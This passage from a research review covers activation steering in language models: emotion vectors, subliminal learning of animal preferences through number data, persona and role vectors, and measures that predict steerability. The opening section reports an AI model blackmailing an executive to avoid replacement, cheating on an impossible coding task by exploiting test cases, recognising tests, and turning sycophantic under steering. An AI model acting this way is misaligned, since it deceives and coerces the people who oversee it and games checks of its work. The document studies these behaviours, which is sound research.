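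Sofroniew and colleagues then added the vectors during tests of misconduct. In one scenario, Claude plays a company's email assistant. It learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In another test, the model has to write a function that sums a list faster than is realistically possible, but it can pass by exploiting a pattern in the test cases. The table shows the rate of misconduct with a coefficient of 0.05, which makes the added vector 5% as long as a typical activation at that layer.

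| Behaviour | No steering | "Desperate" added | "Desperate" subtracted | "Calm" added | "Calm" subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Cheating on the list task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, moving the coefficient for "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. The blackmail figures come from an earlier snapshot of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Adding the "loving", "happy" and "calm" vectors increased sycophancy, and subtracting them made replies harsher. For example, when a user claimed to make paintings that predict disasters, the unsteered model's reply was polite but sceptical. With "loving" added at 0.1, the model called the ability a gift.

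All of these large effects on a capable model are changes in disposition. The unsteered model already blackmailed in some runs and declined in others, so the vector only had to change how often it did each, not supply the plan or the code.

Positive valence alone does not explain the results, since both the "happy" and the "sad" vector reduced blackmail. Behaviours also did not always increase steadily with the coefficient. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a coefficient of about 0.025 and then reduced it, because at higher settings the model angrily exposed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten with. The emotion doesn't always show in the text. On the list task, the model steered with "desperate" cheated while writing in its usual even tone.

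### One vector and several feelings

A feeling has a valence, a holder and a target. In "Alice loves Bob, who hates cats", Alice has a positive feeling towards Bob, and Bob has a negative feeling towards cats. If a researcher adds a love-minus-hate vector at every token, it is unclear which of these should change.

Suppose the model represents each feeling at its verb, and later layers read valence with the same weights w at both verbs. Let the readings be 2 at "loves" and −2 at "hates". Adding αv changes both readings by αw·v. If that change is 3, the readings become 5 and 1, so Alice adores Bob and Bob mildly likes cats. If it is −3, they become −1 and −5, so Alice dislikes Bob and Bob loathes cats. No coefficient can make Alice dislike Bob while Bob likes cats, because the reading at "loves" is always 4 higher than the reading at "hates".

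A real model may not follow this arithmetic exactly, but v still contains nothing about Alice, Bob or cats. The researcher could add v only at "hates", which would give readings of 2 and 1, but then the choice of token specifies the relationship and the vector supplies only the valence. The researcher would also need to know where the model represents each feeling, which for sentiment may be at a comma several words later.

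*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B tracks which attributes belong to which entity by marking each attribute with two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation between them. The indices form a grid in a small linear subspace of the activations. The experiments did not involve feelings, but if feelings work the same way, a love-minus-hate vector will lack the indices, because subtraction cancels whatever the two sides have in common.

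### What researchers have tested

There are few direct tests of target-specific steering. The closest are in the work on Claude, and most of them concern who has a feeling rather than its target. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions, followed by a sentence that mentions both people again. At each mention, the reading for that person's emotion rose in later layers, while the other person's stayed low. They found no lasting representation of any one character's mood. The model seems to retrieve the emotion when it becomes relevant.

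During steering, the prompt largely determined who was described as having the emotion. Adding the "sad" vector led Claude to answer "How does he feel?" by describing a man sitting alone in an empty room. The same vectors also changed what Claude wrote about itself when asked "How do you feel?", though less strongly.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. They computed both sets from dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. The two vectors for any given emotion were nearly perpendicular. After the greeting "Hi, Claude", steering with the vector for a frightened current speaker made Claude plead for help, while the one for a frightened other speaker made it offer reassurance. These are sample replies, and some of the others were garbled, so they show the distinction but don't measure how reliable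 it is. The vectors were much the same for any pair of speakers, which means they represent the emotions of conversational roles rather than of particular people.

One experiment did steer feelings towards chosen targets. Claude compared 64 activities in pairs, and its choices gave each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Sofroniew and colleagues then steered half of the activities by adding an emotion vector only at the tokens that named them. The steered activities gained 212 points on average with "blissful" and lost 303 with "hostile". On the usual Elo scale, an activity that started level with a rival would then win about 77% of their comparisons with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect's size correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's reading had predicted Claude's preferences without steering.

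Here again the researchers selected the target by position. They used a large coefficient, 0.5, and other results from the same study suggest that the model may no longer have registered what the activity was. They asked Claude to describe defrauding elderly people while adding "blissful" at the tokens that named the activity. At 0.3, Claude called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it wrote about making someone's day brighter and mentioned neither fraud nor the elderly. With "hostile" added at 0.5, Claude directed the hostility at the user instead of the fraud, calling the user "a pathetic excuse for a human being".

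A full test of the Alice sentence would change one relationship and check that the others stay the same. It would need many texts with several holders and targets. None of these experiments included such a test.

### How a liking for an animal passes through numbers

A researcher can also build the target into the vector by computing one for "loves cats" instead of love in general. The best evidence that this works comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that referred to the animal, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. Although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers, the student now often named that animal as its favourite.

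Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute most of the effect to a single steering vector. They computed it as a difference of means over the same number prompts:

v = average of (h with "You love cats" − h with a neutral instruction)

The instruction shifts the teacher's activations by roughly v. This makes answers about cats more likely and slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. The filter removes anything about cats but leaves the changes to the numbers. A student with the same starting weights can imitate those changes by shifting its own activations along v, which also makes it favour cats. In a different model, the same preference would correspond to a different vector with different effects on numbers, which would explain why the trait rarely passes between models.

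Blank and colleagues tested this account in both the teacher and the student. The teacher's numbers transmitted almost none of the liking when they removed v but kept the instruction, and did transmit it when they added v without the instruction. In the student, fine-tuning produced a shift closely aligned with v. Adding that shift to an untrained copy made the copy favour the animal, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the effect. Neither intervention accounted for the whole effect in the Qwen 2.5 model, so they do not claim that v explains all of it.

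The steering vectors also predicted which likings would transfer. Across 16 animals, students generally learned to like those whose vectors steered an untrained model well. Steering a Qwen model towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs never worked, and none of these likings transferred. Peacocks were a partial exception, since their vector steered well but students learned the liking only after ten passes through the training data instead of two. Students even learned random vectors, though these gave them no recognisable trait. Transmission therefore depends on whether the model has a usable direction for liking that animal, and for some common animals the difference of means does not find one.

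*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the outcome also depends on training. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights, and its rank sets the size of that addition. Cloud and colleagues had found transfer in open-weight models only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Using higher ranks, Nief and colleagues also found it for eagles, owls and wolves, but not for dolphins at any rank they tried. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, whereas Blank and colleagues report some in a model of the same generation.

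The student's new preference also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training. With an empty system prompt the rate was 12.9%, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. An ordinary steering vector doesn't need a particular prompt to take effect. Nief and colleagues traced most of the effect in the student to the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, which seems to trigger the learned shift.

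Most of these experiments count how often an answer contains the animal's name, but that count would also rise if the vector only made the model more likely to mention cats. Against this explanation, Blank and colleagues note that students that favour cats never name them as their least favourite animal. This suggests that the vector encodes both the valence and its target. Each vector still covers only one such pairing, so steering towards another animal requires a new one.

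Researchers can also train such vectors directly. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a vector optimised to make a model like a chosen animal, trained on 50 sample answers and added at every token in all but the first and last two layers. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that teacher models biased by a trained vector transmit their preferences more strongly than those biased by an instruction, though the same topic can transfer well in one training run and hardly at all in another.

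The account fits less well when the student learns a skill. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that capabilities can also pass through unrelated data, and compares the students with models steered by vectors trained directly on the task. On one task with counts from 0 to 10, the steered model did better than one type of student and worse than another. On counts from 11 to 15, which the teacher's training had not included, the better type of student was right 11.1% of the time and the steered model 0.0%.

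## Character traits compared with knowledge-dependent roles

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as optimism or sycophancy. Researchers can compute one from little more than a short description of the trait. Since the procedure accepts almost any description, others have used it for professions, historical figures and writing styles. This lets us compare traits, which look like pure dispositions, with roles that also require knowledge.

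### From a description to a vector

In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) used the procedure to make a vector for altruism. They described the trait as helping others, often to the speaker's own disadvantage, without wanting anything in return. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 50 moral dilemmas on subjects such as charity and helping colleagues. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, answered each dilemma under five instructions to be altruistic and five to be self-interested. A judge model rated each answer for altruism from 0 to 100, and Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the self-interested answer scored below 50.

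The vector is the difference between the mean activations of the two sets of answers, with each answer's activations averaged over all its tokens. Researchers use the instructions only to produce the examples and leave them out when they test the vector. *Persona Matters* (2026) gives sample instructions for other traits. For humour, the model is told to use jokes and puns, and for hallucination, it is told to make up a plausible answer when it doesn't know the real one.

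Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination. Adding a trait's vector strengthened the trait, and steering towards a trait generally worked better than steering away from it. According to *The Assistant Axis* (2026), they also used the vectors to detect character changes after fine-tuning. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 7B with vectors for the same three traits. Scores from two judge models followed similar curves as the steering coefficient rose.

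Sun and Zhang's altruism vector also changed the model's behavior. In the dictator game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another. The model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 with a coefficient of 3. Subtracting the vector had a weaker effect, and below a coefficient of −2 the model gave more again. Selfishness may therefore have its own direction rather than being the reverse of altruism.

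### Fifty behaviours

The broadest comparison of traits with roles comes from Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, now listed as *What Can We Actually Steer?*. They tested 50 behaviours in five categories:

- personality traits, from the Big Five model (extraversion, agreeableness, openness, conscientiousness and neuroticism)
- misalignment behaviours, such as deception and power-seeking
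- persona archetypes, such as pirates and vegan advocates
- public figures, such as Marie Curie and Alan Turing
- style and format, such as capital letters and double spacing

For each behaviour, the researchers wrote five instructions to show it and paired them with five to show the opposite or something neutral, with 20 questions each. They computed the difference between the mean activations for the two sets at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, then added it at the same layer to steer the model. They compared this steering with a prompt that began "You are" and described the persona. GPT-4.1 rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed the behaviour, using 1,000 test prompts per behaviour.

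| Category | Steering | Prompting the same model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Results for style and format varied widely. Double spacing steered well, but capital letters often came out worse than with a prompt.

Steering also damaged the answers much more than prompting did. GPT-4.1 rated the steered answers' relevance to the question at 44.0 on average, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that Bas and Novak prompted. Coherence averaged 49.3, against about 88 for prompting. These averages cover all the categories together, so some of the answers behind the 90.8 for personality may have strongly expressed neuroticism or extraversion but ignored the question.

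In a separate experiment, Bas and Novak varied the coefficient from 1 to 20. As it increased, the behaviour grew stronger, peaked, and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and were close to zero at the highest settings. Vectors computed from more examples could be used with higher coefficients, but a larger separation between the positive and negative examples did not predict success.

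Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's inner dispositions but cannot inject knowledge. They describe a personality trait as a general tendency that affects how the model speaks, which a single direction can encode. Playing Marie Curie also requires facts, such as her discovery of radium, and a vector that changes the style of an answer does not supply them.

### Knowledge the model already has

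Marie Curie, the central example, is a problem for this explanation. Prompting scored 89.1 on public figures, so the model already had enough stored information to imitate her. (The model was Llama 3.1 8B according to the article's methods, though one caption mentions the older Llama 2 70B.) The vector didn't need to add any facts, but it failed to elicit the ones already stored.

A prompt has an advantage over a steering direction when a role requires recalling specific facts. The words "Marie Curie" stay in the text, so attention in each layer can use them at every new token to retrieve facts relevant to the question, such as her studies in Paris or her work on radium. A steering direction computed as a difference of means averages over all the example questions, so a fact that matters for only one of them nearly disappears. The direction may then represent a general impression of an eminent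 scientist.

Even so, a fixed vector can carry very specific content. Subramani and colleagues found optimised vectors that made GPT-2 reproduce whole sentences. A different kind of vector, or a layer other than 15, might bring out Curie's biography too. Bas and Novak acknowledge that searching over several layers could make some of the failed behaviours work.

The pirate role fits the explanation badly, because talking like a pirate takes a few dozen words and some nautical themes, which is closer to a manner of speaking than to expertise. Bas and Novak count a pirate's vocabulary as external knowledge, but by that standard a neurotic person's vocabulary would count too. Writing in capital letters requires no knowledge of the world, and steering toward it also worked badly.

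How specific the target is may matter more than whether it involves knowledge. Many answers would count as extraverted, but far fewer would pass for Marie Curie's. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) tests steering methods at three levels of detail: what to express, how to express it, and how to put it into text. Control often got worse at the finer levels. The tests covered only language features, sentiment and personality, none of which depends on facts about a particular person.

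The scores also divide the categories less clearly than the conclusion suggests. Misalignment behaviours scored only 4.2 points higher than persona archetypes under steering. They scored 19.3 points lower under prompting, perhaps because safety training makes the model resist instructions to deceive or manipulate. The two categories therefore differ mostly in how well prompting worked. Refusal, the tendency to decline requests, is itself a disposition that steering can strengthen or weaken.

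The categories ranked differently in the coefficient experiment. Persona archetypes and style reached the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviours peaked lower and faded sooner. Public figures came last in both experiments, which is good evidence that they are hard to steer with this method. Bas and Novak do not explain why the other rankings differ, so their results are weak evidence for a general division between traits and roles.

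Hallucination, one of their most steerable behaviours, scored over 60 points higher with steering than with prompting. It involves both a disposition and a capability. Increasing it only requires a stronger tendency to invent answers, but reducing it requires the model to detect when it lacks the information, and even then the model can only acknowledge the gap.

### Occupations inside and outside their field

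If steering affects a role's manner more than its expertise, a model steered to act as a lawyer should be less convincing on legal questions than on others. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, tested almost exactly this with six occupations, including a mergers lawyer, a professor of corporate law and a cashier. Each role answered 15 questions from its own field and 75 from the fields of the other five. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it the top score for staying in role and found it coherent.

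On Qwen 2.5 7B, steering raised the success rate from 9.3% to 32.0%. Steering and a role prompt did about equally well outside the role's field (27.3% and 25.6%), but the prompt did better within it (80.0%, compared with 55.6% for steering).

Bas and Novak's account predicts this pattern, but the wording of the role prompts could also explain it. The prompts spelled out how people in each occupation reason about their subject, which would help most on questions from that subject. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues raised this explanation but did not test it. They also found that combining the prompt with the vector at low strength outperformed the prompt alone by 5.0 to 7.8 percentage points wherever the answers stayed coherent.

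Llama 3.1 8B, the model in Bas and Novak's study, hardly responded to the role vectors, which raised its success rate by at most 7.0 points. A vector for answering in French, which produced fluent French in Qwen, failed in Llama at every strength. Answering in French doesn't require expertise that Llama lacks, so there seems to be a more general problem with this model or this way of steering it. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues suspect their own set-up, because Chen and colleagues steered the same model successfully with a different contrast. Either way, a role vector's failure on Llama is poor evidence that roles in general can't be steered.

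Profession vectors have raised scores on tests of knowledge. In *Designing Role Vectors to Improve LLM Inference Behaviour*, Potertì, Seveso and Mercorio (2025) computed vectors for 29 roles and added them while models answered multiple-choice questions on university-level subjects. The mathematician vector raised an early Qwen model's mathematics score from 24% to 30%.

Several problems weaken this evidence against Bas and Novak. The unsteered model did no better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had shown no mathematical knowledge on these questions. Potertì and colleagues also chose the best layer and token position for each role using the same questions on which they report results, which favours settings that did well by chance. The electronics technician vector helped with mathematics as much as the mathematician vector did, and the geneticist vector helped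 nearly as much. When they asked the steered models to describe what the helpful vectors represented, only 16% of the descriptions matched the intended role. The vectors may have helped the model answer, but probably not by adding the profession's expertise.

### Styles that steer well and badly

Writing styles require hardly any factual knowledge, so on Bas and Novak's account nearly all of them should steer well. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown tested 36 persona vectors for writing preferences on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (July 2026). They tuned the layer and coefficient separately for each vector, which gives each style a better chance than a single fixed layer would, and required an average coherence of at least 75.

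The results still varied widely. The ten most effective vectors in both models included bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal and informal tone, rhetorical questions and words in capitals for emphasis. The ten least effective included rhyme, screenplay format, the style of a tweet, conditional sentences and third-person narration. Emojis worked well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama. Capitals for emphasis did well here, but capital letters did badly for Bas and Novak, whose version may have been stricter. A behaviour's result can evidently depend on how researchers define and tune it.

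Subbiah and colleagues suggest that vectors work best for styles that affect the whole text and that models often use anyway. A formal tone applies to every sentence, whereas rhyme matters mainly at the ends of lines. Rhyme also resembles a capability in that the right word depends on the previous line, so a fixed vector can't specify it. But third-person narration affects the whole text and was also hard to steer, so this explanation doesn't cover every case.

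The vectors were also less reliable outside the short questions used to compute and tune them. When Subbiah and colleagues applied them to writing summaries and emails, many styles became much weaker, especially in summaries. Headings and second-person narration transferred poorly, while tweet style became stronger. Part of the change may come from the judging, because the new tasks used a different judge model and scale.

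Combining vectors weakened them further. With two vectors, the combination method that best preserved both style and coherence on Qwen gave an average style score of 56.4, about 20 points below the same vectors used one at a time. With four, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested styles. Zeng and colleagues tried all 171 pairs of 19 general traits on Qwen3 8B, adding both vectors at full strength. Both traits came through in 64 pairs, one suppressed the other in 67, and both weakened substantially in 40.

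### Traits that resemble competence

Zeng and colleagues also tested traits that sound like abilities, such as resourcefulness, adaptability and awareness of context. Their list of 53 traits also included hyperbole and impoliteness. They called a trait natural if the model scored at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gained no more than 10 points with it. A trait was steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and intractable if it started low and stayed low or if the procedure produced no usable vector.

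All nine agentic traits, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models, but steering raised them by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3 8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. The general traits, such as hyperbole, rose by 21.4 and 11.3 points respectively.

The small gains may only be a ceiling effect, rather than another failure of steering on capabilities, because a model that already sounds resourceful has little room to sound more so. The judge also rated how strongly each reply expressed the trait, not whether a plan would work. A vector could therefore raise the score for resourcefulness without making the model better at solving problems, and a real improvement in problem-solving might not show up in the score.

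### What a model says and what it does

A model's actions can also differ from what it writes when the steered trait is an ordinary disposition. When Sun and Zhang added a vector for forgiveness, the judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving in every game. But in games where another player had betrayed the model, its choices became less forgiving. It wrote at length about rebuilding confidence and then sent only about $30, as a cautious first step.

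Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, found a similar limit for the Big Five traits, which had scored well in Bas and Novak's study. They fitted directions in Llama 3.3 70B to the personality scores of 406 fictional characters. The directions worked well for detecting personality, and steering with the extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose to describe itself. But the directions had little visible effect on open-ended answers, and when the prompt already described an extraverted character, steering didn't change even the choice of statements. They used regression weights and added them only at the last token of the prompt, so their intervention was probably weaker than a persona vector.

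The most systematic study of this gap concerns risk-taking. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models with seven or eight billion parameters each, both while the models answered personality questionnaires and while they played two gambling games. In one game, the player decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other, how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. The researchers took their steering vectors from several sources and counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random vectors produced.

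| Source of the vector | Changed behaviour in the games | Changed answers about itself |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of risk-takers and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | weakly and inconsistently |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

Vectors from descriptions made the models call themselves risk-takers without making them take more risks, even at eight times the usual strength. Vectors from the models' own choices changed how much risk they took but had little effect on how they described themselves. Only vectors from instructions changed both, and much of their effect on behaviour came from cues about quantity, since the instructions told the model to turn over as many cards as possible. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed these and other superficial cues from the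 vectors, 32% of the effect on behaviour remained, too little to distinguish from the effect of random vectors.

Kocielnik and colleagues found that the directions that changed a model's behaviour were almost perpendicular to those that changed its self-description. They could raise reported and actual risk-taking together by combining one direction of each kind. When they reversed the self-description part, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model, so a model can describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

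This seems to conflict with the result for the altruism vector, which came from a description and did change how much money the model gave away. However, Sun and Zhang let the model write out a decision with a justification, so a change in how it talked could influence what it chose. Kocielnik and colleagues read the probabilities of the possible answers without any written reasoning. Neither study tested whether this difference explains the conflicting results.

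### What counts as one disposition

Risk-taking may not be a single disposition inside these models. A vector made from choices in one of two gambling games kept only 7% of its effect in the other. Turning over cards, pumping balloons and describing oneself as bold each fit the definition of a disposition, but they need different vectors. People's risk-taking also varies between areas of life, although psychologists find a general component too.

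The same uncertainty affects altruism. Sun and Zhang made one vector for the model's own altruism and another for how altruistic it expects others to be. The vector for expected altruism changed the model's predictions about other players more reliably than the vector for its own altruism, so the two are at least partly distinct. For the Big Five, Frising and Balcells found nearly perpendicular directions, while *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which the directions depended on one another. The number of separate traits may depend on how researchers compute the vectors.

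A trait's name, such as "extraversion" or "risk-taking", is therefore a poor guide to how many directions a model uses for it. A better test is whether one vector changes the model's choices, its free text and its description of itself in the same way across several tasks. Bas and Novak's score of 90.8 measures only how the text reads to a judge. It doesn't establish that a model steered towards conscientiousness would check its work more carefully, which is how the trait would start to affect whether its answers are right.

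## Whether separation between examples predicts successful steering

If the separation between positive and negative activations predicted which behaviours a vector can control, researchers could skip the rest. Some measures of separation predict success fairly well in tests with multiple-choice questions. Bas and Novak judged free text instead and found no relationship.

### How often steering backfires

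*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) showed that the success of steering varies widely. They computed difference-of-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and tested them on two long-outdated models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. One set tests for short-sightedness by asking, for example, whether the model would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week.

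They measured a model's propensity towards a behaviour as

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

Here y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour, y⁻ is the other answer, and a logit is the score a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Tan and colleagues varied the coefficient α from −1.5 to 1.5, averaged m over the test questions at each setting, and fitted a straight line to the averages. They use the slope of that line to measure steerability. If the slope is 2, raising α by 1 multiplies the odds of y⁺ by e², or about 7, on a typical question.

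The averages hid large differences between questions. For every behaviour, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on some questions, and for several behaviours it did so on almost half. Tan and colleagues call such questions anti-steerable. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the positive answer was A and others when it was B, even though the training data contained equal numbers of each.

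Behaviours that steered well in one model tended to steer well in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset rather than the model. They suggested that some behaviours may not have steered because the data was too small or too poor, because the model does not represent the behaviour linearly, or because what people regard as one behaviour is several inside the model.

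### Measuring separation

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the activations. One of their measures, directional agreement, is the average cosine between the steering vector v and each contrast pair's difference h⁺ − h⁻. It is 1 if all the pairs differ in exactly the same direction. In the worked example with cheerful and gloomy texts, the differences (2, −1, 1) and (4, 1, −3) have cosines of 0.65 and 0.93 with v = (3, 0, −1), so the directional agreement is 0.79.

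Their other measure is the discriminability index d′. It considers only each activation's position along the line through the two averages, and divides the gap between the averages by the typical spread within each class:

d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

Suppose the averages are 2 apart and the positions within each class follow a bell curve. The table compares a narrow spread with a wide one, measured by standard deviation.

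| Gap | Spread | d′ | Misclassified at the midpoint | Negative activations past the midpoint after adding v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 40% | 60% |

The raw distance between the averages is the same in both rows, and adding v moves every activation by the same amount. With the narrow spread, this moves most of the negative activations to the positive side. With the wide spread, 40% of them were already on the positive side, and adding v moves only another 20% there.

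Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

The numerator is the squared length of the steering vector. Each trace in the denominator is the sum of one class's variances over all the numbers in an activation. If an activation had only one number, the SNR would be d′²/2, which gives 2 and 0.125 for the two rows of the table. With more numbers, this relation can fail because the SNR includes spread in every direction, while d′ includes only spread along v. Suppose the activations in the first row also contain 99 numbers, each with a spread of 1 and the same mean in both classes. The SNR then falls to 4/200 = 0.02, while d′ is still 2.

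### Results on multiple-choice questions

Braun and colleagues tested 36 of these multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Higher directional agreement and higher d′ both predicted larger effects and fewer reversals.

In his thesis on the same experiments, Braun also compared the lengths of the individual differences with that of the steering vector. The differences were typically about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The ratio is higher when the differences point in different directions, because they partly cancel when averaged, which makes the vector shorter. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their directional agreement would be the inverse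 of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

The degree of separation between positive and negative activations, particularly along the steering direction, predicted how well a dataset worked for steering, but linear separability alone did not. Braun trained classifiers on 500 positive and 500 negative activations, and they separated the classes almost perfectly even for a behaviour that steered badly. Cover's result makes this unsurprising, since each activation has 4,096 numbers.

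Bhattarai and Alhanai extended the comparison to six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and to 38 datasets on personality and attitudes, truthfulness, and safety. Across combinations of dataset and layer, the correlation between the SNR and Tan and colleagues' steerability slope was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Across all models it was 0.76, so the SNR accounts for about 58% of the variance in steerability. Directional agreement predicted steerability almost as well. Intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the differences between pairs occupy, was a poor predictor.

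Part of this correlation may be built into the measures. For a small coefficient, the change in m on a given question is approximately

change in m ≈ α g·v

where g is the gradient of m with respect to the activation, which describes how sensitive m is to each of the activation's numbers. A longer v therefore tends to give a steeper slope, and the squared length of v is also the numerator of the SNR. To check this, Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the numerator on its own, using the personality datasets. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the squared length alone had correlations of 0.60 to 0.72 with steerability, and in one of them it outperformed the SNR. In the two Llama models, its correlations were only 0.12 and −0.03, while those of the SNR were 0.65 and 0.70. The vector's length therefore cannot explain the whole result.

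In this approximation, the examples determine v, but their separation does not measure g, which depends on how the later layers use the activation and can differ between questions. The product g·v is negative on an anti-steerable question and close to zero wherever the later layers do not use v.

A measure that takes the output into account may therefore predict better. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses linear accessibility, which is high when a concept's representation at a given layer is aligned with the model's output. Across 24 families of two-valued concepts, its highest value in any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Steering had no effect on some concepts that were present in the activations but not aligned with the output. The paper measured steering effects as changes in the probability of particular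 tokens, which favours a measure based on the output. Linear accessibility may work less well for a behaviour such as sycophancy, which has no fixed vocabulary.

### Why Bas and Novak found no relationship

Bas and Novak reported a correlation of −0.045 between separation and steering success across their 50 behaviours. With 50 data points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between this result and correlations of around 0.7. However, they measured both separation and success differently from the work that found those higher correlations.

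Bas and Novak used the raw size of the difference, without dividing it by the spread. Their model was Llama 3.1 8B, in which Bhattarai and Alhanai found a correlation of −0.03 for squared length alone. The two findings agree less closely than that figure suggests, because the rank correlation was 0.49. A few extreme values, perhaps from layers where all activations are large, may have distorted the ordinary correlation. Bas and Novak worked at a single layer, so differences in scale between layers could not have affected their result.

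Raw distance has another flaw, which is that noise makes it larger. If a researcher averages n independent examples on each side, the expected squared length of the resulting vector is

‖v‖² + (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)/n

where v is now the true difference of means. In the example with 100 numbers, the true length is 2. With 10 examples on each side, the expected squared length is 4 + 20 = 24, which corresponds to a length of about 4.9. With 400 examples it is 4.5, or a length of about 2.1. Bas and Novak saw this pattern in their own data: as they added examples, the difference shrank but steering improved. They took this as further evidence that separation is a poor predictor, but it counts only against raw distance. The SNR and d′ would at least take the spread into account.

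It is also unclear what they compared. In one passage they describe separation as a difference in activations, and in another as the difference between the trait scores of the positive and negative examples. Trait scores are a judge's ratings of the example texts, and may have little to do with how the model represents the trait.

Their measure of success was the average trait score after steering, not the increase over the unsteered model, so a model that is already agreeable will score well on agreeableness even with a useless vector. The slope that Bhattarai and Alhanai used does not depend on the starting level. A longer vector also shifts the activations further at any given coefficient, so a larger separation could have lowered the score if the average included the high coefficients at which the text became incoherent.

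The remaining difference is between free text and multiple choice. A multiple-choice test compares the scores of two tokens, so a vector can pass it and still ruin a longer answer. Bhattarai and Alhanai cite evidence that multiple-choice propensity generally matches behaviour in open-ended text, but they did not test free text themselves. Bas and Novak cite Pres and colleagues, who found contrastive activation addition less effective under stricter evaluation than earlier studies had reported. But in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) found steering vectors effective at controlling the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of free-text summaries.

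A fair comparison would calculate d′ and the SNR for the 50 behaviours and measure how much steering increases each behaviour in free text. Neither group did this, so the null result is weak evidence against measures that account for spread. However, those measures have predicted successful steering mainly on questions with two possible answers.

### A bad estimate or no good direction

When steering fails, the difference of means may have missed a direction that works, or there may be no fixed vector that works. More data or a better way of finding the vector could fix the first problem, but the second requires a different kind of intervention. Sprocket Lab's *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning* (2025) describes one alternative, linear steering, which adds Ah + b to the activation h instead of a fixed vector v. The matrix A makes the change depend on the activation, so it can differ from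 text to text.

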